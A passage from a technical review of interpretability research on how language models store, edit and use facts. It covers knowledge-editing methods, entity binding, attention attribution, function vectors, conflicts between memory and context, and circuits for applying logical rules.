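Here x is the signal that the connection carries in each run, and L measures the model's output. The derivative shows how much a small change in the signal would affect that output, and MCircKE averages it over five points between the two runs. MCircKE then keeps the highest-scoring connections (4,000 in GPT-2 Large) and applies LoRA only to the attention heads and MLP layers they link.

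MCircKE scored 50.4 percent in GPT-2 Large, 59.3 in GPT-J and 46.2 in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 35.0, 56.3 and 35.4 for CaKE. A comparison on 1,000 questions in GPT-2 Large suggests that the choice of components matters:

| Components trained | New fact recalled | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | 73% | 68% |
| The whole model | 61% | 39% |
| MLP layers only | 59% | 26% |
| Random connections | 26% | 15% |

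Training only the MLP layers taught the new fact nearly as well as training the whole model, but gave much worse results on multi-hop questions. This counts against the idea that changing what the MLP layers store is enough. But of the 54 attention heads with a clear effect, 31 contributed to both the bridge entity and the final answer, so the circuits were not neatly divided by hop. The search also starts from a prompt that chains the facts together, so the method requires knowing in advance one way a question will use the new fact. Zhao and colleagues tested only one edit at a time.

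### Writing an entity instead of an answer

All of these methods still train the model to output an answer, and Shi argues that this causes the failure on bridge questions. One edit makes the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country, the fine-tuned model answered "Latvia", the word it had learned to output, and the CaKE model answered "Russian", which was still based on her old country. Across the test, between 25 and 56 percent of the wrong answers from fine-tuning and CaKE named the bridge entity, which is Latvia in this example.

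The test has 213 questions in which an edited first fact leads to an unedited second one. Poor recall of either fact alone does not explain the failures. After editing, the models recalled the new fact 97 to 100 percent of the time, and before editing they knew 86 to 91 percent of the second facts. On the same chains with their original facts, the unedited models answered 51 to 54 percent of the questions directly.

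Shi then located the layers in which the second hop uses the bridge entity. Shi took the vector that the unedited model forms for a name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Latvia", and copied it to the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", one layer at a time. On separate questions, the copy helped in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5 7B and layers 6 to 12 of Qwen3 8B, but was useless in the late layers. To find where this use ends, Shi blocked attention to the description from a given layer upwards. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B, blocking from layer 24 preserved 99 percent of the correct answers, but blocking from layer 22 preserved only 86 percent. Shi calls the range between these limits the reading window.

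Within the window, fine-tuning had barely moved the bridge towards the new entity. The measure is the squared distance between the bridge's vector and the vector for the entity's name, divided by the squared length of the name's vector, so 0 means the two are identical. At layer 24, the median distance was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE. The bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38 percent of the questions after fine-tuning and 37 percent after CaKE.

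Correcting this one vector restored most of the lost ability. On sentence-completion versions of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 21 to 28 percent after editing with fine-tuning, CaKE and similar methods. When Shi replaced the bridge's vector with the one for the new entity's name, the scores rose to 54 to 55 percent, slightly above the unedited model's 51 percent on its original facts. The same replacement gave 35 to 45 percent in Llama 3 8B and 45 to 51 percent in Qwen3 8B. Inserting the vector for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. The replacement changed nothing else in the model, so the second hop must still work after fine-tuning.

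From this, Shi derives a principle called the read–write contract: an edit must produce the representation that later computation reads. The method built on it, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to ordinary fine-tuning:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text. In L_read, h is the edited model's vector at the end of a description such as "Yulia Lipnitskaya's country of citizenship", and e is the unedited model's vector for "Latvia" in the neutral sentence. Both come from the layer where the reading window ends. L_keep applies the same measure to three other people to keep the vectors for their countries from changing. The weight w is 3. The training data contains no multi-hop questions, and the model itself supplies the nouns for the descriptions.

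The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, in that order. The last column is the share of previously known facts with the same relation but a different subject that the model retained after the edit.

| | Bridge questions answered | Facts about other subjects kept |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54%, 51%, 52% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30%, 30%, 30% | 42%, 26%, 33% |
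| CaKE | 27%, 34%, 31% | 39%, 25%, 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 53%, 46%, 48% | 98%, 99%, 93% |
| LEGIBLE | 71%, 62%, 63% | 66%, 46%, 62% |

CaKE's practice questions gave no clear benefit over plain fine-tuning here, although they improved the combined score that includes questions ending in the new object. LEGIBLE kept its advantage under a stricter scoring rule that rejects any answer naming the bridge entity or the old answer. It then scored 45 to 53 percent, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the unedited models' own facts and 11 to 21 percent for fine-tuning.

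The most informative control keeps everything fixed except the target vector e. Accuracy was 22 to 23 percent when Shi used the vector that makes the model output the new entity's name, 25 to 27 percent with the name's input embedding, and 15 to 23 percent with an unrelated entity. The improvement therefore comes from the specific vector that the model forms when it reads the name, and the extra training or the choice of layer can't explain it. Across 18 editing methods and variants in Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on the bridge questions correlated at 0.95 with the share of the reading window in which the bridge was closer to the new entity.

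Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5 7B already knew, without adding any information, and the edited facts worked better than the natural ones. Accuracy on the original chains rose from 54 to 67 percent. On questions with second hops that the training had not covered, it rose from 75 to 89 percent, whereas plain fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57 percent. So natural facts also seem to fail partly because the bridge entity takes the wrong form.

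LEGIBLE also helped on other tests. It scored 49 to 63 percent on the bridge questions in RippleEdits, compared with 29 to 31 percent for CaKE. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it scored 78 percent on the MQuAKE bridge questions, compared with 61 percent for the model's own facts and 42 percent for CaKE. Shi also tested Llama 3 8B on the benchmark in which Balesni and colleagues had combined invented facts with natural ones. Fine-tuning scored 17 percent and LEGIBLE 49 percent, while asking the second question directly gave 67 percent.

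### Two explanations for failed edits

One explanation for these failures is that knowledge is spread across the model, so changing a fact in one place leaves other copies of it or routes to it intact. The other is that edits write an answer where later layers need an entity. The evidence supports each explanation for a different type of question.

When the edited fact is the second hop, where the edit is made clearly matters. PMET, ROME and AlphaEdit all change what the model retrieves when a prompt names the subject, but they fail when the model has to work the subject out. This contradicts the claim that one small edit is enough. IFMET's comparison shows that editing deeper layers and using two-hop prompts both help, but how much they help is less certain, because a model can also score well on these questions by overusing the new object.

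When the edited fact is the first hop, the form of the bridge entity explains the results better than the edit's location does. Replacing one vector restores the chain without changing the weights, but only one type of target vector works. AlphaEdit's results also fit this account. It edits the subject's early MLP layers and does not target the bridge, yet the bridge ended up closer to the new entity in 68 percent of the reading window, and accuracy was high. On this view, an edit's location matters mainly because it affects what the later layers receive.

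Under the second explanation, targeted intervention can therefore still work, but with a different target. ROME targets the weights that store the fact, whereas LEGIBLE targets a vector at a particular token and layer and changes weights throughout the model to produce it. LEGIBLE's success is therefore not evidence that facts are stored in a few layers, and it gives little support to the linear part of the account. Shi fitted a single linear map to convert bridge vectors into the vectors for names, using half of a set of authors. For the other half, the map gave a two-hop accuracy of 23 to 27 percent, no better than the 27 percent without intervention, while inserting the correct vector for each author gave 39 percent. The conversion seems to need a separate correction for each fact.

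The drawback is that LEGIBLE damages other facts. It preserves more of them than fine-tuning does, but in Llama 3 8B it still lost more than half of the known facts about other subjects with the same relation, while AlphaEdit lost almost none. Holding more subjects fixed reduces the damage. On a development set for Qwen2.5 7B, the share of facts kept rose from 64 percent with three subjects held fixed to 80 percent with 30, with no loss of accuracy on bridge questions.

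It is also unclear how well the method scales. Shi gave nearly every edit its own copy of the model. When one set of weights had to hold 213 rewritten facts, accuracy on the new second hops rose from 75 percent to only 81, instead of 89. A deployed model might need thousands of edits. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The models had already learned about all the bridge entities, so the experiments do not cover the original two-hop curse, where the bridge is an invented person and the model has no established way of processing the name. Shi used only the two compositionality tests from RippleEdits, so it remains untested whether a fact written in this form would also support logical consequences, such as Prince being his new sibling's sibling.

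## Circuit studies: how models use facts stated in the prompt

Editing changes what a model has stored, but many questions depend on a fact that only the prompt states. Given the prompt "Ann is in Rome. Bob is in Oslo. Ann is in", a competent model continues with "Rome", although its weights don't store this fact about Ann, and it should answer "Oslo" if the two cities are swapped. There is no stored fact for ROME to edit or for a map fitted to stored facts to read out. The model has to link each person to a city, find the city that goes with Ann, and copy it to the end of the prompt. To find out how models do this, researchers look for circuits, which are small sets of attention heads and MLP layers that interventions show to carry out a behaviour.

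### What stays linear in an attention head

For the position q that receives information, an attention head computes

score_k = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) / √d

a_k = exp(score_k) / Σ_j exp(score_j)

output = Σ_k a_k W_OV x_k

Here x_k is the residual stream vector at position k, which can be q or any earlier position. W_Q, W_K and W_OV are matrices fixed by training, and d is the dimension of the vectors the head compares. The second line, a softmax, turns the scores into attention weights.

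If the attention weights a_k are held fixed, the output is linear in the vectors x_k. But the attention weights themselves depend on products of two vectors, passed through an exponential. In the example, suppose that a head at the final "in" gives "Rome" a score of 4, "Oslo" a score of 0, and everything else a score too low to matter. The attention weights are then 0.98 and 0.02, and the output is

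0.98 W_OV x_Rome + 0.02 W_OV x_Oslo

This accurately describes what the head moved. If the last sentence is changed to "Bob is in", the vectors at "Rome" and "Oslo" stay the same because they come before the change. The attention scores swap, so the head outputs mostly Oslo, but the linear map with the old attention weights still gives Rome. The linear description leaves out why the head attends to one position rather than the other, and the answer depends on that.

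Adding the name as another input to the linear map doesn't help. Let n be 1 when the question is about Ann and 0 when it is about Bob, and let r and o be the vectors for Ann's and Bob's cities. The right output is nr + (1 − n)o, which multiplies the name input by the city vectors. It is linear in the cities for a given name, but no single linear map works for both names.

The head can give "Rome" a high score for Ann only if the vector at "Rome" already contains something that matches Ann, which an earlier head must have put there. The vector at the first "Ann" can't carry information about "Rome" instead, because that "Ann" comes before "Rome" and can't receive information from it. In the three-stage account of recall, the model adds the subject's attributes to the subject's vector, but here the attribute's vector has to carry information about the subject.

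### How models bind names to attributes

Researchers call the link between Ann and Rome binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models use abstract labels called binding IDs. On this account, the vectors at "Ann" and "Rome" share one label, and those at "Bob" and "Oslo" share another. To answer a question about Ann, the model looks for the city with Ann's label. In one test, they swapped the internal vectors of two attributes, such as Rome and Oslo. The model still paired each attribute with its original entity, as expected if the label is part of the vector and the position doesn't matter.

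Later studies found that much of this label encodes order, such as whether a pair came first or second in the text. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested whether order is enough when the list is longer. They studied nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, testing all nine on two binding tasks and two of the models on ten.

Their method uses pairs of prompts for which each possible mechanism predicts a different answer. In a shortened example, the original prompt lists who loves what (Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie, Tim tea) and ends with a question about what Tim loves. The second prompt has a different list (Joe ale, Ann pie, Pete jam, Tim tea) and ends with a question about what Ann loves. The team copied the last token's vector from the second run into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer.

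| What the copied vector carries | Predicted answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| The position of the right clause (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

The team calls the first three mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive. With 20 pairs or groups in the prompt, the positional mechanism dominated at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers in Gemma 2 2B. Many other answers came from clauses near the predicted one, so the model seems to represent the position only imprecisely.

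The other two mechanisms make up for this, and which one matters more depends on word order. For "What does Tim love?", the answer, "tea", comes after "Tim" in the prompt, so it can carry information about Tim and the lexical mechanism works. For "Who loves tea?", the models rely more on the reflexive mechanism, because the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea" and can't carry information about it.

The reflexive result might have a simpler explanation: the copied vector already contained the word "pie". To rule this out, the team replaced the second prompt's answer with "cod", which doesn't occur in the original prompt. Copying the vector at the usual layer didn't make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The earlier vector must therefore hold a pointer, which works only if the prompt contains the word it points to.

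Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a simple formula for the score of the item in clause i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

N is a bell curve centred on the clause i_P that the positional mechanism favours, and its width σ varies along the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with the clause. On held-out combinations in Gemma 2 2B, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 means identical. A version that uses position alone to pick a single clause scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all clauses as equally likely.

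That comparison makes the two new mechanisms look more important than they are. Without the lexical and reflexive terms, the bell curve scores 0.76 on average across the three places the answer can occupy in a clause. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from allowing the position to be blurred.

The balance also shifted when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences, up to 10,000 tokens in total, between the clauses. The lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first clause. The researchers suggest that this may explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models make poor use of information from the middle of long prompts. How reliably a model uses a fact from the prompt can thus depend on where the fact appears, and the localised account of stored facts includes no such dependence.

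### Vectors that hold a location

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces binding from start to finish in Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. In its two-character stories, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla then fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds.

They found a pattern they call a lookback. The model copies one piece of information, such as "second character", to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token alongside content the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When an attention head compares the two tokens, the pointer matches the address, so the attention score is high and the head copies the content to the later token. This lets the model store the content before it processes the question.

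The model answers in two lookbacks. In the first, it uses the character and container in the question to find the right drink's place in the order, such as "second drink mentioned". In the second, it uses that place to retrieve the word "coffee".

The clearest evidence comes from a second story in which Carla goes first and fills her container with tea. The team copied the final token's vector from this story into the original one, where the right answer was "coffee". When copied after layer 56, the vector made the model answer "tea" in all 80 test cases, because it already contained the word. When copied between layers 34 and 52, it consistently made the model answer "beer". Beer isn't the right answer in either story, but it is the first drink in the original, just as Carla's tea is the first drink in the second. At these layers the vector encodes the drink's position in the story but doesn't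 yet contain its name.

A probe trained to find "coffee" at the final token might therefore fail until the late layers, even though earlier layers have already determined which drink the model will name. With only two characters, every drink is either first or last in the list, the positions where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the positional mechanism strongest. The model might need the other mechanisms too for stories with more characters.

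Prakash and colleagues also show how patching one place at a time can miss such a step. When they added a sentence about whether Bob can see what Carla does, the model used another lookback to update Bob's beliefs. They could change the answer by patching the vectors of this sentence in layers 10 to 23 or those of the question and answer tokens after layer 31. In the layers between, patching either place alone had no effect, but patching both worked, probably because patching only one pairs a new pointer with an old address or an old pointer with a new address.

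### What attribution graphs leave out

The same problem affects the graphs that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Anthropic introduced the method for making these graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. It holds the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run, so the effect of one feature on another is linear. This works well when the main question is which stored facts the model combined. For the prompt about Ann, such a graph would mainly show that "Rome" in the prompt led to "Rome" in the answer.

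In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) call this a serious gap in Anthropic's earlier work that makes the graphs useless for many prompts. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The old graph has a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that token.

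Their solution starts from the score before the softmax, which is linear in each of its two vectors separately. Suppose the vector at the receiving position is a sum of features v_i with strengths f_i, and the vector at the other position is a sum of features v_j with strengths g_j. Leaving out scaling, constants and errors, the score is then

score = Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (v_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K v_j)

Each term measures how much one pair of features contributes to the head's attention. The team also calculates how much each head contributes to each link in the graph, and uses this to decide which heads to examine.

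For "Aunt Sally", the important heads combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. The team suppressed the feature for aunt and uncle names at "Sally", but only in the input these heads used to compute their attention scores. The model then gave generic aunt names instead. To get this effect, the team had to change roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of the other heads, which suggests that those heads normally compensate, as in the self-repair experiments.

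In another case, which involves a stored fact, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another group did so when it didn't. The team had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input used to compute these heads' attention scores changed the answer to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. So even knowledge from training can affect an answer through where heads attend, without the model first producing the fact as an output that a linear map could read.

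These are individual examples, and the method explains attention scores better than it explains attention weights. A high score at one position matters only relative to the scores at other positions, and the team still has to look for important competing positions by hand. The team also left positional information out of the "Aunt Sally" analysis and lists entity binding as future work.

Newer work addresses parts of this problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) takes the space in which attention heads compare vectors and splits it into a few interpretable parts, some corresponding to categories of meaning and others to binding. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that it attends to fewer positions. Across ten attribution graphs, accounting for 90 percent of the effects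 took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in ordinary GPT-2. However, these simpler graphs describe a model that researchers altered to make it easier to interpret.

### Tasks that fit into one vector

There is also evidence that models use some prompts in a simpler way. If a prompt lists pairs such as "hot: cold, big: small" and ends with "up:", many models infer the task from the examples and answer "down". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry the inferred task as a single vector, which can also make the model perform that task when added to its activations on other prompts.

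To find these heads in GPT-J, they recorded each head's average output at the last token over many prompts for one task. Then they ran prompts with the example answers shuffled, replacing one head's output at a time with its recorded average. The ten heads that best restored the right answer across tasks were mostly in the early-middle layers. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is that task's function vector.

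Adding this vector at layer 9 made GPT-J perform the task without examples. Across six tasks, such as finding opposites, plurals and capitals, accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent. In Llama 2 70B it rose from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. The tests used only words the model got right when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite 67.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent without the vector.

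Some function vectors can be combined by addition and subtraction. One vector makes the model copy the first item of a list, another makes it copy the last, and a third makes it name the capital of the first country. Adding the second to the third and subtracting the first produces a vector for naming the capital of the last country. This vector worked 60 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when GPT-J was given ten examples.

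This is a success for linear descriptions, but the vector only specifies which task to do, and the rest of the model carries it out. The vector's effect falls sharply when it is added in late layers, so it seems to trigger nonlinear computation in the layers that follow. The model still has to retrieve the capital from its weights and the list item from the prompt.

Results for some other list tasks were much worse. For the opposite of the last word, accuracy was 25 percent with ten examples, 2 percent with the function vector and 7 percent with the sum of vectors. For the plural of the last word, the figures were 90, 28 and 29 percent. Poor results aren't always caused by difficulty selecting the last word, since the past-tense vector scored 18 percent on the last word of a list and only about 20 percent on single words. Capitalising the first letter of the last word worked well, with 95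 percent accuracy using the summed vector.

None of these tasks requires binding, because "first" and "last" mean the same in every list. A function vector is an average over many prompts, so details specific to one prompt, such as Ann being in Rome, largely average out. The vector could encode the task of naming a person's location, but finding Ann's location in the current prompt would still require attention weights computed from that prompt.

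### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

In the example about Ann, the model can get the answer only from the prompt, but often it also has an answer stored in its weights. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Pythia 1.4B gave the city from the prompt in 26 percent of cases and the memorised capital in 43 percent.

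They then looked for heads that favoured one answer over the other. Multiplying the output of a single "memory head" by −0.7 raised the share of answers from the prompt to 86.2 percent and cut the share of memorised ones to 4 percent. This effect didn't carry over to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts and where the same change made both kinds of answer rarer. The head mostly promoted geographical words, so it may supply places and have no general role in choosing between memory and the prompt.

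*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) claimed more broadly that memory heads and context heads are separate groups with opposite roles. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, also traced a competition between recall and copying, and found attention positions that control its outcome. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced that paper's main results in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found much less specialised heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

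The heads' roles also change with the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, removed heads from Gemma 2B one at a time. Using prompts that stated a false answer in one sentence, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased that answer's probability. When a coherent passage supported the false answer, removing two of these heads reduced its probability instead. For one head, the change went from +0.13 to −0.17.

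Combining interventions didn't work reliably either. With such a passage in the prompt, the model gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li, Chen and Tong could still steer models well with about five heads. They chose heads that helped in every type of conflict, recorded their outputs in a first run, and added scaled copies of them in a second. Individual heads therefore influence which source the model uses, but a head's effect depends on the input.

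Small changes in wording can matter more than the choice of model. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models. Larger models tended to give memorised answers more often. But in Qwen3 14B, replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia 2.8B, inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of prompt-based answers from 29 to 93 percent. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, the same text lowered that share by tens of percentage points.

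The evidence on further training is mixed. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in three model families. Tuning kept the same heads but changed how strongly they acted, and the tuned models rejected short false statements more often. Fouilhé and colleagues found that, on average, the share of memorised answers rose by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral 3 but fell by 12.7 points in post-trained Qwen3 models.

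Scale alone hasn't removed the conflict between the prompt and a model's learned knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) tested models on tasks where they should use the passage they are given. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted what the model had learned than when there was no contradiction.

### Edited facts in context

An edited fact faces the same competition, but standard tests usually present the edited statement on its own. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests edits with one sentence added before the statement. In one example, an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, and the added sentence says that he started playing basketball in high school. An edit counted as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens contained the new answer and not the old one. The table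 gives success rates after 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. CoRE, the paper's own method, is a version of MEMIT that makes the edit produce similar internal vectors after different opening sentences.

| Sentence before the prompt | MEMIT | PMET | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 79.1% | 92.4% |
| Contains the old answer | 46.4% | 36.0% | 55.4% |
| Contains a word related to the old answer | 72.7% | 57.6% | 83.1% |
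| Contains a word related to the new answer | 88.0% | 76.3% | 93.2% |

The second row is ambiguous, because the model may be copying "basketball" from the prompt. The third row is better evidence that the old fact survives. Its sentences contain words such as "FIBA", basketball's international federation, so the model has to supply "basketball" from its weights. The related word alone, without a sentence around it, reduced MEMIT's success almost as much, to 73.2 percent. The model also attended to such words more than chance would predict. In a separate test with a shorter answer window, sentences with related words reduced MEMIT's success to 73.9 percent when they came from the user, but only to 86.5 percent when they were plain text before the prompt.

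Conversation can make an edited model drop the new answer without returning to the old one. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model edited to name Richard Dawkins as the author of *Misery*. The model recalled that Dawkins is a biologist, and its answers about who wrote the book became confused. In 22 percent of the samples, the edited model retracted the new answer but didn't settle on either one.

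Stating the new fact in the prompt avoids having to find the right weights to change, and it worked best when Cohen and colleagues tested whether models also update the facts that follow from an edit. But other text in the prompt can easily override it. *SAKE* (2025) found facts supplied this way vulnerable both to prompts that question the new answer and to prompts that insist on the old one. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) also found them fragile when prompts challenged the new answer over several turns. Under the same challenges, facts written into the weights with ROME and MEMIT stayed fairly stable in Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but not in Llama 2 7B.

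## Circuit studies: how models apply logical rules

When a prompt states where Ann is, the model only has to find the right word and copy it. Applying a logical rule is harder because the answer also depends on the form of the premises. *A Implies B* (2024) studies a small problem of this kind. The rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true. The model has to write a short proof that gives the truth value of C, here "A is true. A or B implies C; C True." The letters vary at random between problems, so the model can't answer from a stored association.

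If the first rule said "and" instead of "or", the proof would begin with B, because B being false is what stops the rule from applying. (C would then be undetermined.) The first letter of the proof therefore depends on the facts and the operator together:

| Rule | A true, B false | A false, B true |
|---|---|---|
| A or B implies C | A | B |
| A and B implies C | B | A |

No single linear map gives the right letter in all four cases, just as in the earlier example where exactly one of two statements must be true.

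### Four groups of heads

The first letter is the hardest part of the proof. Before writing it, the model has to find the rule about C, find the relevant facts and choose between them in one pass. When the models got an "or" question wrong, the error was always in this letter.

The researchers studied Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on the "or" version only, where the two models wrote correct proofs about 70 and 83 percent of the time. To find the heads involved, they changed the variable in the question from C to E, which changes the first letter from A to D. They then copied one head's output at a time from the changed prompt into the original and measured how far the model's preference moved from A to D. In Gemma 2 9B, this picked out 13 heads in four groups:

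1. Rule-locating heads, in layers 19 to 23, act at the "C" in the question. The main one puts over 85 percent of its attention on the conclusion of the rule about C.
2. Rule-moving heads, in layers 20 to 24, act at the last token of the prompt. They attend mostly to the "C" in the question and copy what the first group left there.
3. Fact-processing heads, in layers 24 to 26, also act at the last token. The main one puts about 60 percent of its attention on the right fact, "A is true".
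4. Decision heads, in layers 28 and 30, attend to the right letter itself. When the model is correct, about 80 percent of the main one's attention goes there.

Mistral 7B has the same four groups, between layers 9 and 19. In both models, nearly all of this activity comes after the question. The models don't work out C while reading the rules and facts, a pattern the researchers call lazy reasoning. When a model later writes out the rule in its proof, it uses the rule-locating and decision heads again.

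MLP layers other than the first had little effect in this search. In the localised account, these layers do the lookup, but here attention carries out most of the computation that depends on the question. The fixed-weights description of attention therefore leaves most of that computation unexplained.

### Testing each role

A head's attention pattern suggests its role but doesn't prove it, so the researchers tested the roles by changing one part of the prompt and patching one part of a head. A head attends to positions whose key vectors match its query vector, and the value vectors at those positions determine what it copies.

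For the rule-moving heads, only the value vectors mattered when the question changed from C to E. These heads attend to the same place whatever the question is, and only the content there differs.

To test the rule-locating heads, the researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged. They copied the key vectors from the swapped prompt into the original, so that a head locating the rule about C would attend to the wrong position. This impaired the model most when the keys belonged to rule-locating heads.

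For the last two groups, they made A false and B true, which changes the first letter from A to B. In Mistral 7B, copying keys from the facts had a clear effect for only one set of heads, which includes two of the fact-processing heads. It moved the model's preference about a third of the way to B. Copying the decision heads' keys had little effect, but copying their query vectors at the last token did have an effect. The decision heads therefore receive the result from earlier heads and use it to choose a letter, rather than reading the truth values themselves.

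The researchers then tested whether the circuit is enough on its own. They ran the original prompt but held every head outside the circuit at its output from the prompt about E. A score of 1 means the model prefers A to D as strongly as it normally does, and −1 means it prefers D to A just as strongly.

| Heads free to respond to the original prompt | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
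| The whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Without rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The circuit restores 94 and 98 percent of the preference, and all four groups are necessary. But D is the answer to a different question, so the score mainly shows that the circuit finds the right rule. The evidence for how the models choose between A and B, which is the logical step, comes from the test with swapped facts, where individual heads had smaller effects. The experiments also never held the MLP layers fixed.

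Only Gemma 2 27B was tested on both "or" and "and". It has similar groups of heads, plus two heads in layer 23 that attend to the operator in the relevant rule. Changing "or" to "and" in the input to these heads strongly affected the answer. The researchers had too little computing power to analyse this model fully, so the evidence is weakest for the step that depends most on the form of the rule.

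### Small models trained on the same task

The same researchers trained small transformers without MLP layers only on a longer version of this problem, in which two rules separate the facts from each conclusion. The smallest model to reach 100 percent accuracy had three layers with three heads each.

This model divides the work between its layers differently. If the question concerns the chain without an operator ("or" or "and"), layer 2 puts the answer at the question's variable, where a linear probe can find it 97 percent of the time, and layer 3 only passes it on. If the question concerns the chain with the operator, the first two layers prepare a partial answer. A probe on this partial answer always returned a true variable when the operator was "or" and a false one when it was "and". Layer 3 then seems to find the chain's starting variables and use them to narrow the choice.

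This is one way to solve the problem in the table above, since the operator determines whether the model should look for a true variable or a false one. When the researchers replaced the partial answer with one from a prompt with the other operator, accuracy fell from 100 to 71 percent.

They conclude that the small model mixes steps that Mistral and Gemma keep separate. Size may explain this, but the small model also lacks MLP layers, solved a longer problem and was trained only on that problem. Still, two models can solve the same task with different circuits, so a circuit found in a small model is only a hypothesis about a large one.

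### A function stored as positions

In the logic problems, words such as "or" have a fixed meaning that the model learned in training. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) studies a case where the prompt defines the operation. Suppose the prompt states that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and gives the example "B S D = pink blue pink". The model has to work out what S does and apply it to "A S B". The answer is "blue red blue", because S gives the colour of the second argument, then the first, then the second again.

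Their transformer has two layers that read the prompt and two that write the answer. It got 94 percent of new combinations right, using three steps:

1. It describes the example by position. Pink belongs to D, the third symbol in "B S D", and blue belongs to B, the first, so S means "third, first, third".
2. It attaches the new symbols to these positions. In "A S B", red is now first and blue is third.
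3. It goes through "third, first, third" and writes the colour attached to each position.

The researchers swapped the position information for A and B inside one head. The main output head then attended to the colour that belonged to the other position, as predicted. Accuracy fell only to 76 percent, because other heads partly perform the same function. Shuffling the positions at random did not have this systematic effect.

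Tang and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the function from the model's internal vectors, but the probes did no better than chance at any position. The positions themselves form clear clusters in the model's vectors, so the parts of the operation are easy to read, but no single vector seems to represent the whole function. In GPT-J, by contrast, Todd and colleagues found function vectors, each of which could make the model perform a task such as finding opposites or capitals.

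The circuit also depends on the order of symbols used in training, where the function symbol always came second. When the researchers wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B", accuracy fell to chance. They found a similar circuit in a slightly larger model with up to five arguments, but it is not yet known whether large language models use one.

### Searching for a proof

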